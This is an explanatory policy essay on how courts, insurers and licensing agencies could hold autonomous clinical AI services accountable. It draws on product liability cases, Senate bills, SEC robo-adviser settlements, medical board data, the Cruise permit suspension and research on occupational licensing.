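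Product liability instead depends on whether the product was defective. A unit has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, and the maker has to pay even if it was careful. For a design defect, many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. A maker can also be liable for an inadequate warning.

Leaving the forgotten question out of the design is a fairly simple design defect, since adding it would have taken almost no effort. The skipped question looks more like a manufacturing defect, because the service was designed to ask it and didn't. Yet every copy of the model is identical, and this one worked the way such models work, with some randomness in what they write. Courts have not settled how to classify this kind of error. Warnings are also a problem. Makers of prescription drugs and devices normally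 warn the doctor, who warns the patient, but here there is no doctor to pass the warning on.

Which kind of suit he brings also affects how much he can recover. In 2026, California caps compensation for pain in malpractice cases at $470,000 if the patient survives, but it has no such cap in defective product cases. A company with a provider's license might try to argue that the malpractice cap applies to it.

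### Is a chatbot a product?

Courts have often refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covers objects, not the ideas in a book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under state law.

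The leading ruling on chatbots went partly the other way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. On that reasoning, a jury could consider whether a renewal service that never asks about bleeding is defectively designed. A chatbot that asks every question and then tells the man that black stools are harmless is harder to classify, because the fault is in what it says.

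Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for the AI they design, train and deploy. The law may be moving that way, but the *Garcia* ruling only allowed a case to continue, and the standard for that is much lower than the standard for making a company pay.

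Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company could still argue that the man would have bled anyway, or that he should have mentioned the ibuprofen.

Two bills in the Senate would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from suits over errors that arise when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The RISE Act would not affect this case, because no professional was using the software. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

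### A reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI?

Under either kind of suit, a court needs something to compare the software with. The obvious choice is a reasonable human clinician, the standard in the Cicero Institute's bill. Courts have long experience with this standard, and under it a patient gives up no protection by choosing software over a clinic. But it excuses software for human limitations. A busy doctor might reasonably overlook one interaction in a list of 14 drugs, while a program can check all 91 pairs in a second.

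A court could instead ask what a reasonable AI system would have done, using well-built competitors as the comparison. This would push companies to keep up with one another. But if the competitors all rent the same general model, they may all make the same mistake. Following industry practice has not always been a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held this owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

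The third possibility is to require the service to meet both standards, asking what a reasonable clinician would ask and checking what a reasonable program would check. Companies could fairly object that they would owe patients more than a human doctor does, and that some companies might add a nominal doctor just to get the easier standard. For prescription renewals, requiring both still seems right because the extra checks take so little effort. The case is weaker for open-ended diagnosis, where nobody can yet say what a reasonable AI system would catch.

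A company whose software outperforms the average doctor should still be liable for its careless mistakes, because courts judge the care that one patient received. Suppose doctors miss a serious bleeding risk in 20 of every million prescription renewals and the software misses five. If all five injured patients win $400,000 each, the company pays $2 million, or $2 per renewal. Doctors who paid the same amount for all 20 would pay $8 per renewal, so the safer service would also be cheaper to insure.

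The trouble with this calculation is that doctors pay for very few of their mistakes. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Software can keep a transcript of every question it asked, so its mistakes may be much easier to prove. If half of the patients injured by the software won and only 2 percent of those injured by doctors did, the company would pay $1 per renewal and the doctors 16 cents. The service would then cost about six times as much to insure, even though it injured a quarter as many people. This seems to be the best argument for limiting an AI company's liability, at least while suing doctors remains so difficult.

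Better software may also change doctors' duty of care. A doctor can already face a claim for following an AI's wrong recommendation or ignoring its correct warning, according to *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* from Sermo, a company that runs a social network for doctors. If AI becomes clearly better at noticing bleeding risks, a jury could decide that a reasonable doctor would have used it.

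### Who pays under each proposal?

| Proposal | Who is liable | Who pays for the missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The supervising clinician and institution at first, then the developer as autonomy grows | Unclear, because the service is autonomous but the drug is risky |
| Cicero Institute | The licensed company | The company, but perhaps less than the full amount during the trial period |
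| AMA | Each party, according to what it controlled and knew | Mainly the developer, and possibly the clinic that chose the service |

Penn LDI's table of the Bressman proposal pairs high autonomy with low-risk tasks. It makes clinicians and institutions liable for higher-risk functions, and developers liable as systems gain independence. These two rules are compatible as long as regulators never let software do risky work alone. Utah's plan for apixaban would eventually allow that, and the proposal doesn't specify which rule would prevail.

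The Cicero Institute's bill handles duty well by establishing a provider-patient relationship whenever a licensed company treats a particular patient who reasonably relies on the service. The company therefore couldn't claim that it had only sold software. But during the provisional period, a company that substantially complied with the law would get a cap on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and other non-financial losses. Each state would set the amount of the cap, which wouldn't apply to gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct.

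Suppose the man has $90,000 in hospital bills, a jury values his pain at $600,000, and the state sets the cap at $250,000. He gets $340,000 instead of $690,000. A cap like this costs retired people the most, because they have no lost wages to claim, and they are also the most likely to take blood thinners. The institute defends it as a way to encourage companies to enter the market. That goal is reasonable, but the cap would apply when the state knew least about the service, and injured patients would bear part of the financial loss while the state learned more.

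Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) objects that the bill also shields the medical director, the only physician in the structure, from liability. The objection is partly right. A director who approved a list of questions that left out bleeding should be held responsible, but the bill rules out only "per-se" liability, so it seems to leave room for a suit over the director's own carelessness.

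The AMA's October 2026 brief would assign responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm," as Nonalgorithmic quotes it. Developers would answer for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. In the AMA's view, doctors should not have to protect patients from AI harm when so much is beyond their control, Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. For the missed bleed, this test would sensibly assign responsibility to the developer, which chose the questions and could most easily have added one.

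In November the AMA went further and asked legislatures to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its errors, according to Bettelheim. These requests are in some tension with the AMA's insistence that physicians stay in charge of care. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete lab results, which a doctor may have no way to check. Protecting her in that case is fair. But a doctor who is safe from suits whenever she uses a product as intended has less reason to look for its mistakes. A narrower law could limit protection to errors she couldn't reasonably have discovered.

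Contracts can change who pays under any of these plans. In an Alabama case over a death after heart screening, Bettelheim reports, the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) describes the same pattern in software that writes medical notes, where the vendor disclaims responsibility and the clinician signs. With an autonomous service, no doctor makes the final decision, but the service could still require a clinic to reimburse it for patients' claims. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's brief criticizes such requirements, known as indemnification clauses. A licensing law could make them unenforceable when a patient is injured.

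### Insurance

A court judgment is worth little if the company can't pay it, a problem that people with claims against the bankrupt Character Technologies may face. Insurance is the usual solution, but the market for AI insurance is still unsettled.

Malpractice policies generally cover the professional services of the clinicians they name, and many don't mention AI. A doctor who follows bad advice from software is probably covered, but a prescription renewal that no clinician made may not be. Since January 2026, insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business liability policies. A few insurers instead sell special coverage for AI. One product at Lloyd's of London pays if a model's performance falls below the level the insurer originally accepted, which would help after a bad update but not with a mistake the model had always made. Doctronic said it had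 obtained malpractice insurance for its AI.

The AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and the Cicero bill would do so. The bill's example of suitable coverage is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, much like a doctor's policy. Companies would also have to post a bond of at least $50,000.

Those amounts suit a doctor better than software. If an update removed the bleeding question and 30 patients each had a $400,000 injury claim, the claims would total $12 million, and the policy would pay only $3 million. Insurers are wary of AI partly because so many claims could arrive at once. The bill tells the state to consider the number of patients when it sets the amount, so a state could require far more than $3 million, and it should do so for a large service.

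### What happened with robo-advisers

Some financial companies already owe duties for what their software does. A robo-adviser asks clients about their goals and risk tolerance, then uses software to choose and manage their investments. The firm registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers but doesn't require the software to pass a test first. The firm owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act with care and put their interests ahead of its own.

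In 2017 the SEC told robo-advisers that this duty applied to them. It also asked them to consider whether their questionnaires collected enough information to give suitable advice, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017). A similar rule could have helped the man on apixaban. Two years later, the SEC explained that the duties of care and loyalty don't vary with the type of advice, though a firm and its client may agree on a limited service, according to Morgan Lewis' *In Focus Deciphering the SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers*. The SEC's interpretation (2019) doesn't address impersonal advice, which isn't tailored to a particular person.

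The first penalties came in December 2018 and were small. Wealthfront, which managed more than $11 billion, had told clients in a tax-saving program that it would watch their accounts for wash sales. These happen when an investor sells something at a loss and buys it back too soon to claim the loss on her taxes. Wealthfront didn't monitor the accounts, and wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of them over more than three years. It paid $250,000, or $1 for every $44,000 it managed. A much smaller firm, Hedgeable, paid $80,000 after it advertised returns based on less than 4 percent of its client accounts, according to SEC (2018).

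Schwab's case was far larger. Its robo-adviser kept between 6 and 29.4 percent of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). The firm said that a disciplined method determined the amount, but its own analysis showed that under most market conditions, holding this much cash would earn clients less for the same risk. Schwab's bank profited by lending the cash out. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab agreed to pay about $52 million in profits and interest plus a $135 million penalty, all for the harmed clients, and to hire an independent consultant. Like the other two firms, it neither admitted nor denied the findings.

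In that settlement, the regulator got money for clients whose own lawsuit had failed. Six days earlier, a federal judge had dismissed their class action over the same cash holdings, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC slams Schwab for 186M over misleading no hidden fee ads* (2022).

All three cases were mainly about what the firms told clients. The SEC never had to decide whether the software's investment choices were careless, so robo-advisers are a better precedent for a duty of loyalty than for a duty of care. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, argues that robo-advisers can meet the duty of care and that regulators should worry more about loyalty, because a firm can program its conflicts of interest into an algorithm. The comparison is also limited because Schwab could repay its clients, whereas no payment can undo an injury such as a hemorrhage.

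### What a license adds to a lawsuit

The man could sue without any licensing law, but he would have to work out which company to sue, prove it owed him a duty, and hope it had enough money to pay him. Under the Cicero bill, the license holder would be an obvious defendant, with insurance and an official whose job includes accepting legal papers. The company would also need tail coverage, which pays for claims that arrive after a policy ends, for one year longer than patients have to sue for malpractice.

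A duty of loyalty covers conduct that malpractice suits mostly miss. Suppose a service owned by a pharmacy chain keeps sending patients to the chain's stores, where each pays $15 more, too little for any lawyer to take the case. The state could compare the service's referrals with the regional average, and if they were much higher, the company would have to prove it had a good reason. But another clause would treat the duty as met if the company disclosed the affiliation at the time, even if a doctor might reasonably have recommended somewhere else. This weakens the protection a good deal, since a sick person is unlikely to shop around because of a notice on a screen.

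The state could also demand records before anyone sued. Hedgeable was penalized partly for failing to keep required documents, and the director of the state licensing agency could subpoena an AI company's documents and testimony. This power matters most when many patients have the same small problem and none of them knows about the others.

However, the bill would let a company delete its copy of an old version after two years while requiring its tail coverage to last longer. In a state that gives patients three years to sue, the man could sue while the insurer would still pay valid claims, but after the company had deleted the software that failed to ask him about bleeding.

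## Could a licensing board discipline an AI system?

The power to demand a company's records protects patients only if the agency acts on what it finds. Medical boards have long had this power over doctors, with mixed results.

### How boards discipline doctors

The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) shows how few complaints lead to a penalty. The board oversees about 155,000 doctors.

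| July 2024 to June 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 9,707 |
| Complaints sent to investigators | 1,012 |
| Investigations sent to the state attorney general | 445 |
| Formal accusations filed | 239 |
| Disciplinary actions of all kinds | 364 |
| Licenses revoked or surrendered (included above) | 126 |

The rows count partly different cases because a complaint can take years to resolve. The average times for each stage add up to roughly three years for a case that needs the board's most thorough kind of investigation. The first stage alone averaged 162 days as of June 2026, according to the board's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). The board can act faster in an emergency, and it obtained 30 interim suspension orders that year.

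Many complaints fail for lack of evidence. *Board Enforcement Data* (2025) explains that the board must close a complaint if it lacks sufficient grounds to act. In almost a fifth of the cases that the board's complaint unit closed outright, the complainant had stopped responding.

Robert Oshel and Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen compared the states in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. They counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practice, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. Boards took 1,196 such actions in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. The FSMB's census (2025) counted 1,082,187 licensed physicians in the country in 2024.

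Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, and neighboring Indiana's took 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think Ohio's doctors behave 11 times worse, so they attribute the gap to the boards. They are probably mostly right, but some of the variation may come from reporting. They found no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, while the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 16 suspensions by that board. Some of those suspensions may involve other professions the board licenses.

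The boards blame their circumstances. HealthLeaders Media reported that Humayun Chaudhry, the FSMB's president, warned against ranking boards because their money, staff, independence and legal powers differ so much. The FSMB also says that hospitals, doctors and others report too little misconduct. North Carolina's board now opens over 70 percent more investigations a year than it did in 2020, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). These explanations are fair, but patients in states with weak boards are still less protected.

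Boards and hospitals report their actions against doctors to a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, and insurers report malpractice payments. Hospitals must check it before they appoint a doctor. Patients can't look up a doctor there because federal law keeps the reports confidential, according to the data bank's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026). But some boards publish their own orders. Massachusetts, for example, posts them by month with each doctor's name in *Disciplinary and Other Board Actions*.

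### What discipline is for

Discipline can remove a dangerous practitioner, correct one who made a mistake, deter others, and inform the public. How well it does each of these changes when the practitioner is software.

A company can switch off every copy of a dangerous AI system within minutes, whereas a doctor who has lost her license may keep seeing patients illegally. But a company could get around a revocation in a way a doctor can't, by closing and selling its software to a new company that then applies for a license. The Cicero Institute's bill requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10 percent of an applicant. Checking whether those owners or the software had been involved in an earlier revocation would be more useful here.

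Penalties have to deter the company because a model, unlike a doctor, does not fear them. In a 2024 Medscape survey, 24 percent said that board complaints affected their interactions with patients a lot (Becker's ASC, *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once*, 2024). A company is more likely to compare costs. If it saves $2 million by skipping a round of tests, and the state catches one such company in four, the fine has to exceed $8 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable. Few licensing agencies impose fines that large. Suspension is a better deterrent because a company with more business loses more money from it.

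Correction may work better for software than for people. *The Likelihood That Remedial Continuing Medical Education (CME) Reduces Disciplinary Recidivism* (Arnhart, Wenghofer and Pei, 2024) followed 4,061 doctors after their first serious discipline. Within five years, boards had disciplined 35 percent of them again. The odds of repeat discipline were about 40 percent lower for doctors whose boards had ordered them to take courses, although boards may have chosen courses for the doctors who were easiest to help. PBI Education, which runs such courses, concedes in *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* that there is no straightforward way to measure whether they prevent repeat offenses.

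A licensing board can test a corrected AI system on the case it got wrong, along with a thousand variations, before patients use it. A doctor's encounter with a patient can't be repeated this way to see whether the doctor has learned. The correction could still cause a new mistake elsewhere, so the board would have to test more than the original fault.

The case for publicizing disciplinary action is stronger for AI systems than for human professionals, because software has no privacy or career to protect. A public register could list the product, version, underlying model, fault and correction. If the fault was in the model, other companies that use it would know to check their own products. A board might reasonably delay an entry that would help someone exploit an uncorrected weakness.

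Some of the grounds on which boards discipline doctors wouldn't apply to software. Drug or alcohol abuse, illness and sexual misconduct accounted for more than a fifth of California's disciplinary actions that year. Negligence would still apply, and *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* reports that it was the most common ground for discipline in the five most populous states, at 28.7 percent of offenses.

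### Sanctions for software

Bressman and colleagues, whose list appears in Penn LDI's table, mainly propose sanctions for the AI system. The Cicero Institute's bill targets the company instead, giving the state agency roughly the same powers over it that a medical board has over a doctor. The middle column shows what each sanction could mean for a service that renews prescriptions.

| Sanction | For a renewal service | Bressman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
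|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimand or fine | The state criticizes the company or makes it pay | Not listed | Yes |
| Probation | The service continues, but the company reports every renewal of the affected drug | Yes | Yes |
| Required fix | The company corrects its dose check and passes a new test | Yes | Possible as a condition of probation |
| Narrower scope | The service may no longer renew blood thinners | Possible as an added safeguard | Yes |
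| Suspension or revocation | The service stops, temporarily or for good | Yes | Yes |
| Public register | Anyone can look up the fault and the plan to correct it | Yes | Not listed |

A state should want a clear power to order a company to fix its software, because otherwise it might punish the company while the software kept making the same mistake. It should also want the power to impose fines, since a company could treat a forced correction alone as ordinary maintenance.

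Probation could be a more serious sanction for software than it is for doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook leave probation out of their count because most of its conditions are unenforceable. A board may order a doctor to have a chaperone present during pelvic exams, for example, but no inspector is in the room. A renewal service can record everything it does, so a board could check every renewal of a particular drug during probation.

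The Cicero bill also requires the state to support any discipline with written findings backed by substantial evidence, and it lets the company challenge the discipline in court. Doctors have similar protections because a mistaken suspension can destroy a career. Those protections make less sense when a state pauses one version of a program for a week. A state could allow short, narrow restrictions on weaker evidence and require full proof before revoking the license.

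### When suspension hurts patients

If a board suspends a family doctor, perhaps 2,000 patients have to find another one. An AI service that renews prescriptions might have 300,000 patients. Suppose an update causes a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 renewals, and each patient renews once a month. The service would endanger 30 people a month. If the board suspended it, 5 percent of its patients, or 15,000 people, might be unable to get their blood pressure pills elsewhere in time. If more than one in 500 of them came to serious harm, the suspension would hurt more people than the faulty update would in a month.

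A board that made this calculation would hesitate to suspend the service, and the company would know it. The threat of suspension would therefore become less credible as the service grew, which is the opposite of what a regulator wants.

Smaller steps would avoid much of this problem. The board could order the company to restore the previous version, stop renewing prescriptions for the affected drug only, or take no new patients. Restoring the previous version is usually best if an update caused the fault, but it's possible only if the company has kept that version and the model's developer still offers the old model. A licensing law could make both a condition of the license.

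The state should also plan ahead for a full suspension. The Cicero bill requires each company to plan for insolvency, revocation or leaving the market, and to transfer patients' data to another custodian within 72 hours. The bill doesn't list suspension among those events, and patients whose records were transferred would still need someone to refill their prescriptions. The state could require the company to pay clinics in advance to take urgent cases, much as the company has to pay for insurance.

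Scale also has advantages for patients. When a doctor has made the same dosing mistake for years, investigators may have to read hundreds of charts to find everyone affected. With complete logs, a company could search for every weekly drug that its software had renewed as a daily one, warn those patients the same day, and correct every copy of the software. Someone would still have to match the logs with hospital records to find out who had been hurt.

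### What happened to Cruise

The closest example of a state disciplining an autonomous system is California's use of permits for driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or operate the cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held permits from both. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, the DMV had the company halve its fleet in the city while the agency investigated.

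On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play all of it but had internet trouble, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud.

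On October 24 the DMV indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test its cars with a human at the wheel, so the state had in effect moved it back to supervised practice.

Cruise later paid fines totaling about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. It paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal highway safety agency, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

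Losing the permits did far more damage. Within two days Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It then recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, it cut about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The suspension was only one reason, as General Motors also cited the cost and growing competition. Still, other driverless car companies had good reason to notice what happened to Cruise after it was not fully open with its regulator.

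The DMV acted 22 days after the crash, while a serious case at the same state's medical board can take three years. The DMV could act that quickly because few people depended on Cruise. A stranded passenger could take a taxi, a bus or a car from Waymo, Cruise's main competitor. Suspending the only service that renews prescriptions in a rural county would be a harder decision for a state.

The case also shows how much a regulator can depend on the company it regulates. The DMV needed Cruise's own video to understand the crash, and a patient's family or a medical board would similarly need evidence from the company after a chatbot gave bad advice.

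### Giving a ticket to a car without a driver

Until recently, California police could do little about minor traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice carries no fine, but it goes to the DMV, which can consider it when deciding whether to act against the company's permit. The DMV's 2026 regulations also let it limit the size of a fleet or where and in what conditions the cars may drive, so it no longer has to choose between a warning and a suspension.

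Medicine could use something similar. A pharmacist who receives a renewal with the wrong dose could notify both the company and the board. One notice might mean little, but 40 from different pharmacies in a week would suggest a bad update. In California, members of the public file nearly two-thirds of the complaints about doctors, but patients often can't tell that a dose is wrong, so pharmacists' notices would work better than waiting for patients to complain.

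### What a board would need

An investigation of an AI service would need doctors to judge whether the advice was careless and engineers to trace the mistake to its source, since the right sanction depends on that source. The California board pays its outside medical consultants $75 an hour to review complaints, and few engineers who understand these systems would work for that rate. The Cicero bill makes the agency director the only authority that can discipline a licensed AI company, so the director could not leave the clinical questions to the medical board and would need doctors on staff or under contract.

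The board would also need evidence that the company can't edit. The Cicero bill's version records would be unalterable but would leave out many outside models. A state could fill part of that gap by requiring a secure copy of everything each patient told the service and everything it answered or ordered. Investigators could then see what the service did, even if they might not be able to rerun the model. The copy would contain very sensitive information, so an independent custodian should hold it and release it only for an investigation.

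The Cicero bill would require incident reports even for near misses, but it leaves the deadline to the agency. A deadline of weeks would be too long for a service that can repeat a mistake thousands of times a day. Companies will report more near misses if the board keeps those reports confidential and doesn't punish honest ones. The penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger than the penalty for the incident.

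A fee modeled on doctors' fees would not raise enough to pay for all of this. California's medical board spent about $77.6 million in the year to June 2025, or about $500 per doctor, and more than three-quarters of it went to enforcement. If the state licensed 20 AI companies and charged each $500, the resulting $10,000 might pay one engineer for two weeks. A fee of 10 cents per patient encounter would raise $2 million from 20 million encounters, enough for perhaps eight specialists, including overhead. A small state would still struggle to hire them, so several states would do better to share one team of investigators, with each state keeping the final decision on its own licenses.

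## Does licensing protect the public or the incumbents?

An agency that licenses medical AI services needs doctors to judge whether the software met the standard of care, but those doctors may earn their living from the work the software would take over. Economists have raised this kind of objection to professional licensing for decades. They use the term "capture" for a regulator coming to serve the people or companies it regulates.

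### How a profession could capture its license

Legislatures let members of a profession decide who may join because few other people can judge the work. But members can charge more if they admit fewer newcomers. They rarely have to acknowledge this motive, or even notice it, because almost any barrier to entry can look like a safety measure. Patients, for example, can't easily tell which barriers to becoming a doctor make care safer.

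The politics also favor the profession. Suppose a ban on AI prescription renewals costs a million patients $24 a year each and brings 1,000 doctors an extra $24,000 each. Few patients would write to a legislator over $24, but the doctors could afford a lobbyist.

*Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2004) retells a story about a governor who asked the representatives of a trade whether they wanted a licensing law to protect the public or to create a monopoly. Their spokesman smiled and answered, "a little of each."

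The main alternative theory is that licensing solves an information problem. If patients can't tell good doctors from bad ones, bad doctors can undercut good ones, and licensing removes the worst. Both theories predict that licensing will reduce the number of practitioners, raise their earnings, and have the profession's support, so none of these facts can show which theory is right. But Law and Kim point out that the theories differ about quality, which should improve if licensing solves an information problem and stay the same or get worse if it only protects incumbents.

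### What licensing costs

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used differences between states in which jobs need a license. Opticians, for example, need one in Texas but not in Louisiana. For each occupation in each state, they measured the share of workers with a license, then compared wages, hours and employment where that share was unusually high or low.

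Kleiner and Soltas estimate that going from no licensed workers to all licensed workers in an occupation raises wages by 15 percent and cuts employment by 29 percent. They also estimate that licensing reduces the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12 percent. Customers value the licensed work more, but this offsets only 80 percent of the price increase.

Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss because newcomers have to spend time and money on training, and higher wages make up for only about 60 percent of what they spend. States often exempt people who already do the job, as West Virginia did for many of its doctors in the 1880s. Existing practitioners can therefore gain from a law that makes their successors worse off, which fits the capture theory well.

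These figures don't apply to doctors, because every state licenses them, which leaves no comparison group. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated beyond their data to occupations that every state licenses, and estimated that licensing raises what customers will pay by 50 percent, enough to make licensing worthwhile overall. But patients might pay more for a licensed doctor because they trust the license, even if the care is no better.

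### Does licensing improve quality?

Most modern studies find that licensing does little to improve quality. A 2015 White House report reviewed 12 studies and found gains in quality in only two. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that wants states to repeal many licenses, quotes Kleiner's conclusion that licensing has done little for quality, health or safety.

A 2016 study by Kleiner and colleagues is especially relevant to AI because it concerns scope of practice. It compared states that let nurse practitioners prescribe more independently with stricter states. The stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent, but the researchers found no difference in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Both are blunt measures of a checkup's quality, so the study could have missed smaller benefits.

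The evidence from a century ago is more favorable to licensing. Law and Kim studied 11 occupations between 1880 and 1930 and found that licensing restricted entry into only four of them, including medicine. States with stricter medical licensing had lower infant and maternal mortality and lower death rates from appendicitis, where a competent doctor could make a difference. They did not have lower death rates overall, or from cancer or diabetes, which doctors could do little about for most of that period. Licensing did not raise doctors' incomes, and courts decided more malpractice appeals in states that had it, perhaps because licensing made the standard of care clearer.

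Midwives provide a cleaner test, because one person was usually responsible for a birth at home. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared deaths in childbirth as 22 states and at least a dozen cities began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, from about 700 at the time. The paper found no similar pattern in deaths from infections unrelated to childbirth, which makes it less likely that better hygiene in general explains the result.

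Doctors were campaigning against midwives during the same years, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. They blamed midwives for infections after childbirth, though studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Midwives attended about half of births in 1900 but only 9 percent in 1940. Licensing saved lives, but its supporters included competitors who wanted midwives gone.

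Doctors' own licenses have a similar history. According to *Licensing American Physicians*, mainstream doctors first promoted licensing to push aside homeopaths and eclectics. They later allied with the educated members of both groups and combined licensing with public health reforms, because licensing alone had little appeal to legislators.

Clinical AI today is closer to midwifery in 1900 than to modern nursing, because some of its sellers have never had to pass any test. A basic test could therefore remove dangerous products. The modern studies mostly cover states that license a fairly safe trade or tighten existing rules. The case for a first, basic license is therefore much stronger than the case for each requirement a state might add later.

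### Nurse practitioners in the emergency room

*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) provides the best recent evidence that professional training matters. It examines 1.1 million emergency room visits in the veterans' health system, which has let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision since December 2016.

Emergency rooms give nurse practitioners the healthier patients, so a simple comparison would mislead. Chan and Chen instead compared patients who came to the same emergency room at similar times but found different staff on duty. Patients who arrived when more nurse practitioners were working were more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to their health.

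Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners kept patients 11 percent longer than physicians did and spent 7 percent more on their care. Their patients also had 20 percent more preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days, but there was no significant difference in deaths. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, but having them treat a quarter of the patients would still cost the system an extra $129 million a year. If they treated the quarter with the simplest cases, the extra cost would be about a fifth of that.

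The AMA uses the study in its campaign against independent practice by nurse practitioners, for example in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. The study supports the AMA's position on complex emergencies, but it is weaker support for a general rule because the gap was smaller for simpler cases and the study did not cover primary care. It also compared nurse practitioners with physicians, but for a patient in a rural county, the alternative to a nurse practitioner may be no care at all.

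Chan and Chen also found much larger differences within each profession than between the two. If an emergency room picked one nurse practitioner and one physician at random, the nurse practitioner would be better up to 38 percent of the time. A patient can therefore learn something from a license about the average member of a profession, but little about the person treating her. A rule that treated all AI as worse than all doctors, or as better, would have the same weakness. A state could do better by licensing each AI service on its own measured results, since software can keep records that make those results easier to compare.

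### When a board of competitors acts

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practicing dentists. Dentists complained to the board that non-dentists were whitening teeth at lower prices. Although the state's dental statute did not mention whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the businesses left the market.

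The FTC charged North Carolina's dental board with unfair competition. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state's own decisions, so the board claimed immunity as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board, 6–3. The Court reasoned that people who compete in a market may confuse their own interests with the state's, even in good faith. If such people hold a controlling number of a board's seats, the board is immune only if it acts under a clear state policy to limit competition and the state actively supervises it.

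Active supervision takes more than a right to object. The Court listed four requirements:

- The supervisor has to review the substance of the board's decision, so checking that the board followed its procedures is not enough.
- The supervisor must have the power to veto or change the decision.
- The state must actually make a decision. The possibility that it might have stepped in doesn't count.
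- The supervisor can't be a competitor in the same market.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented. Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine* describes his view that antitrust law doesn't apply to state agencies and that the dental board was one. Alito also thought the ruling would leave states guessing about which members count as competitors and how many competitors it takes to control a board. These practical complaints are fair, but under his rule a state could exempt any group of competitors from antitrust law by calling it an agency.

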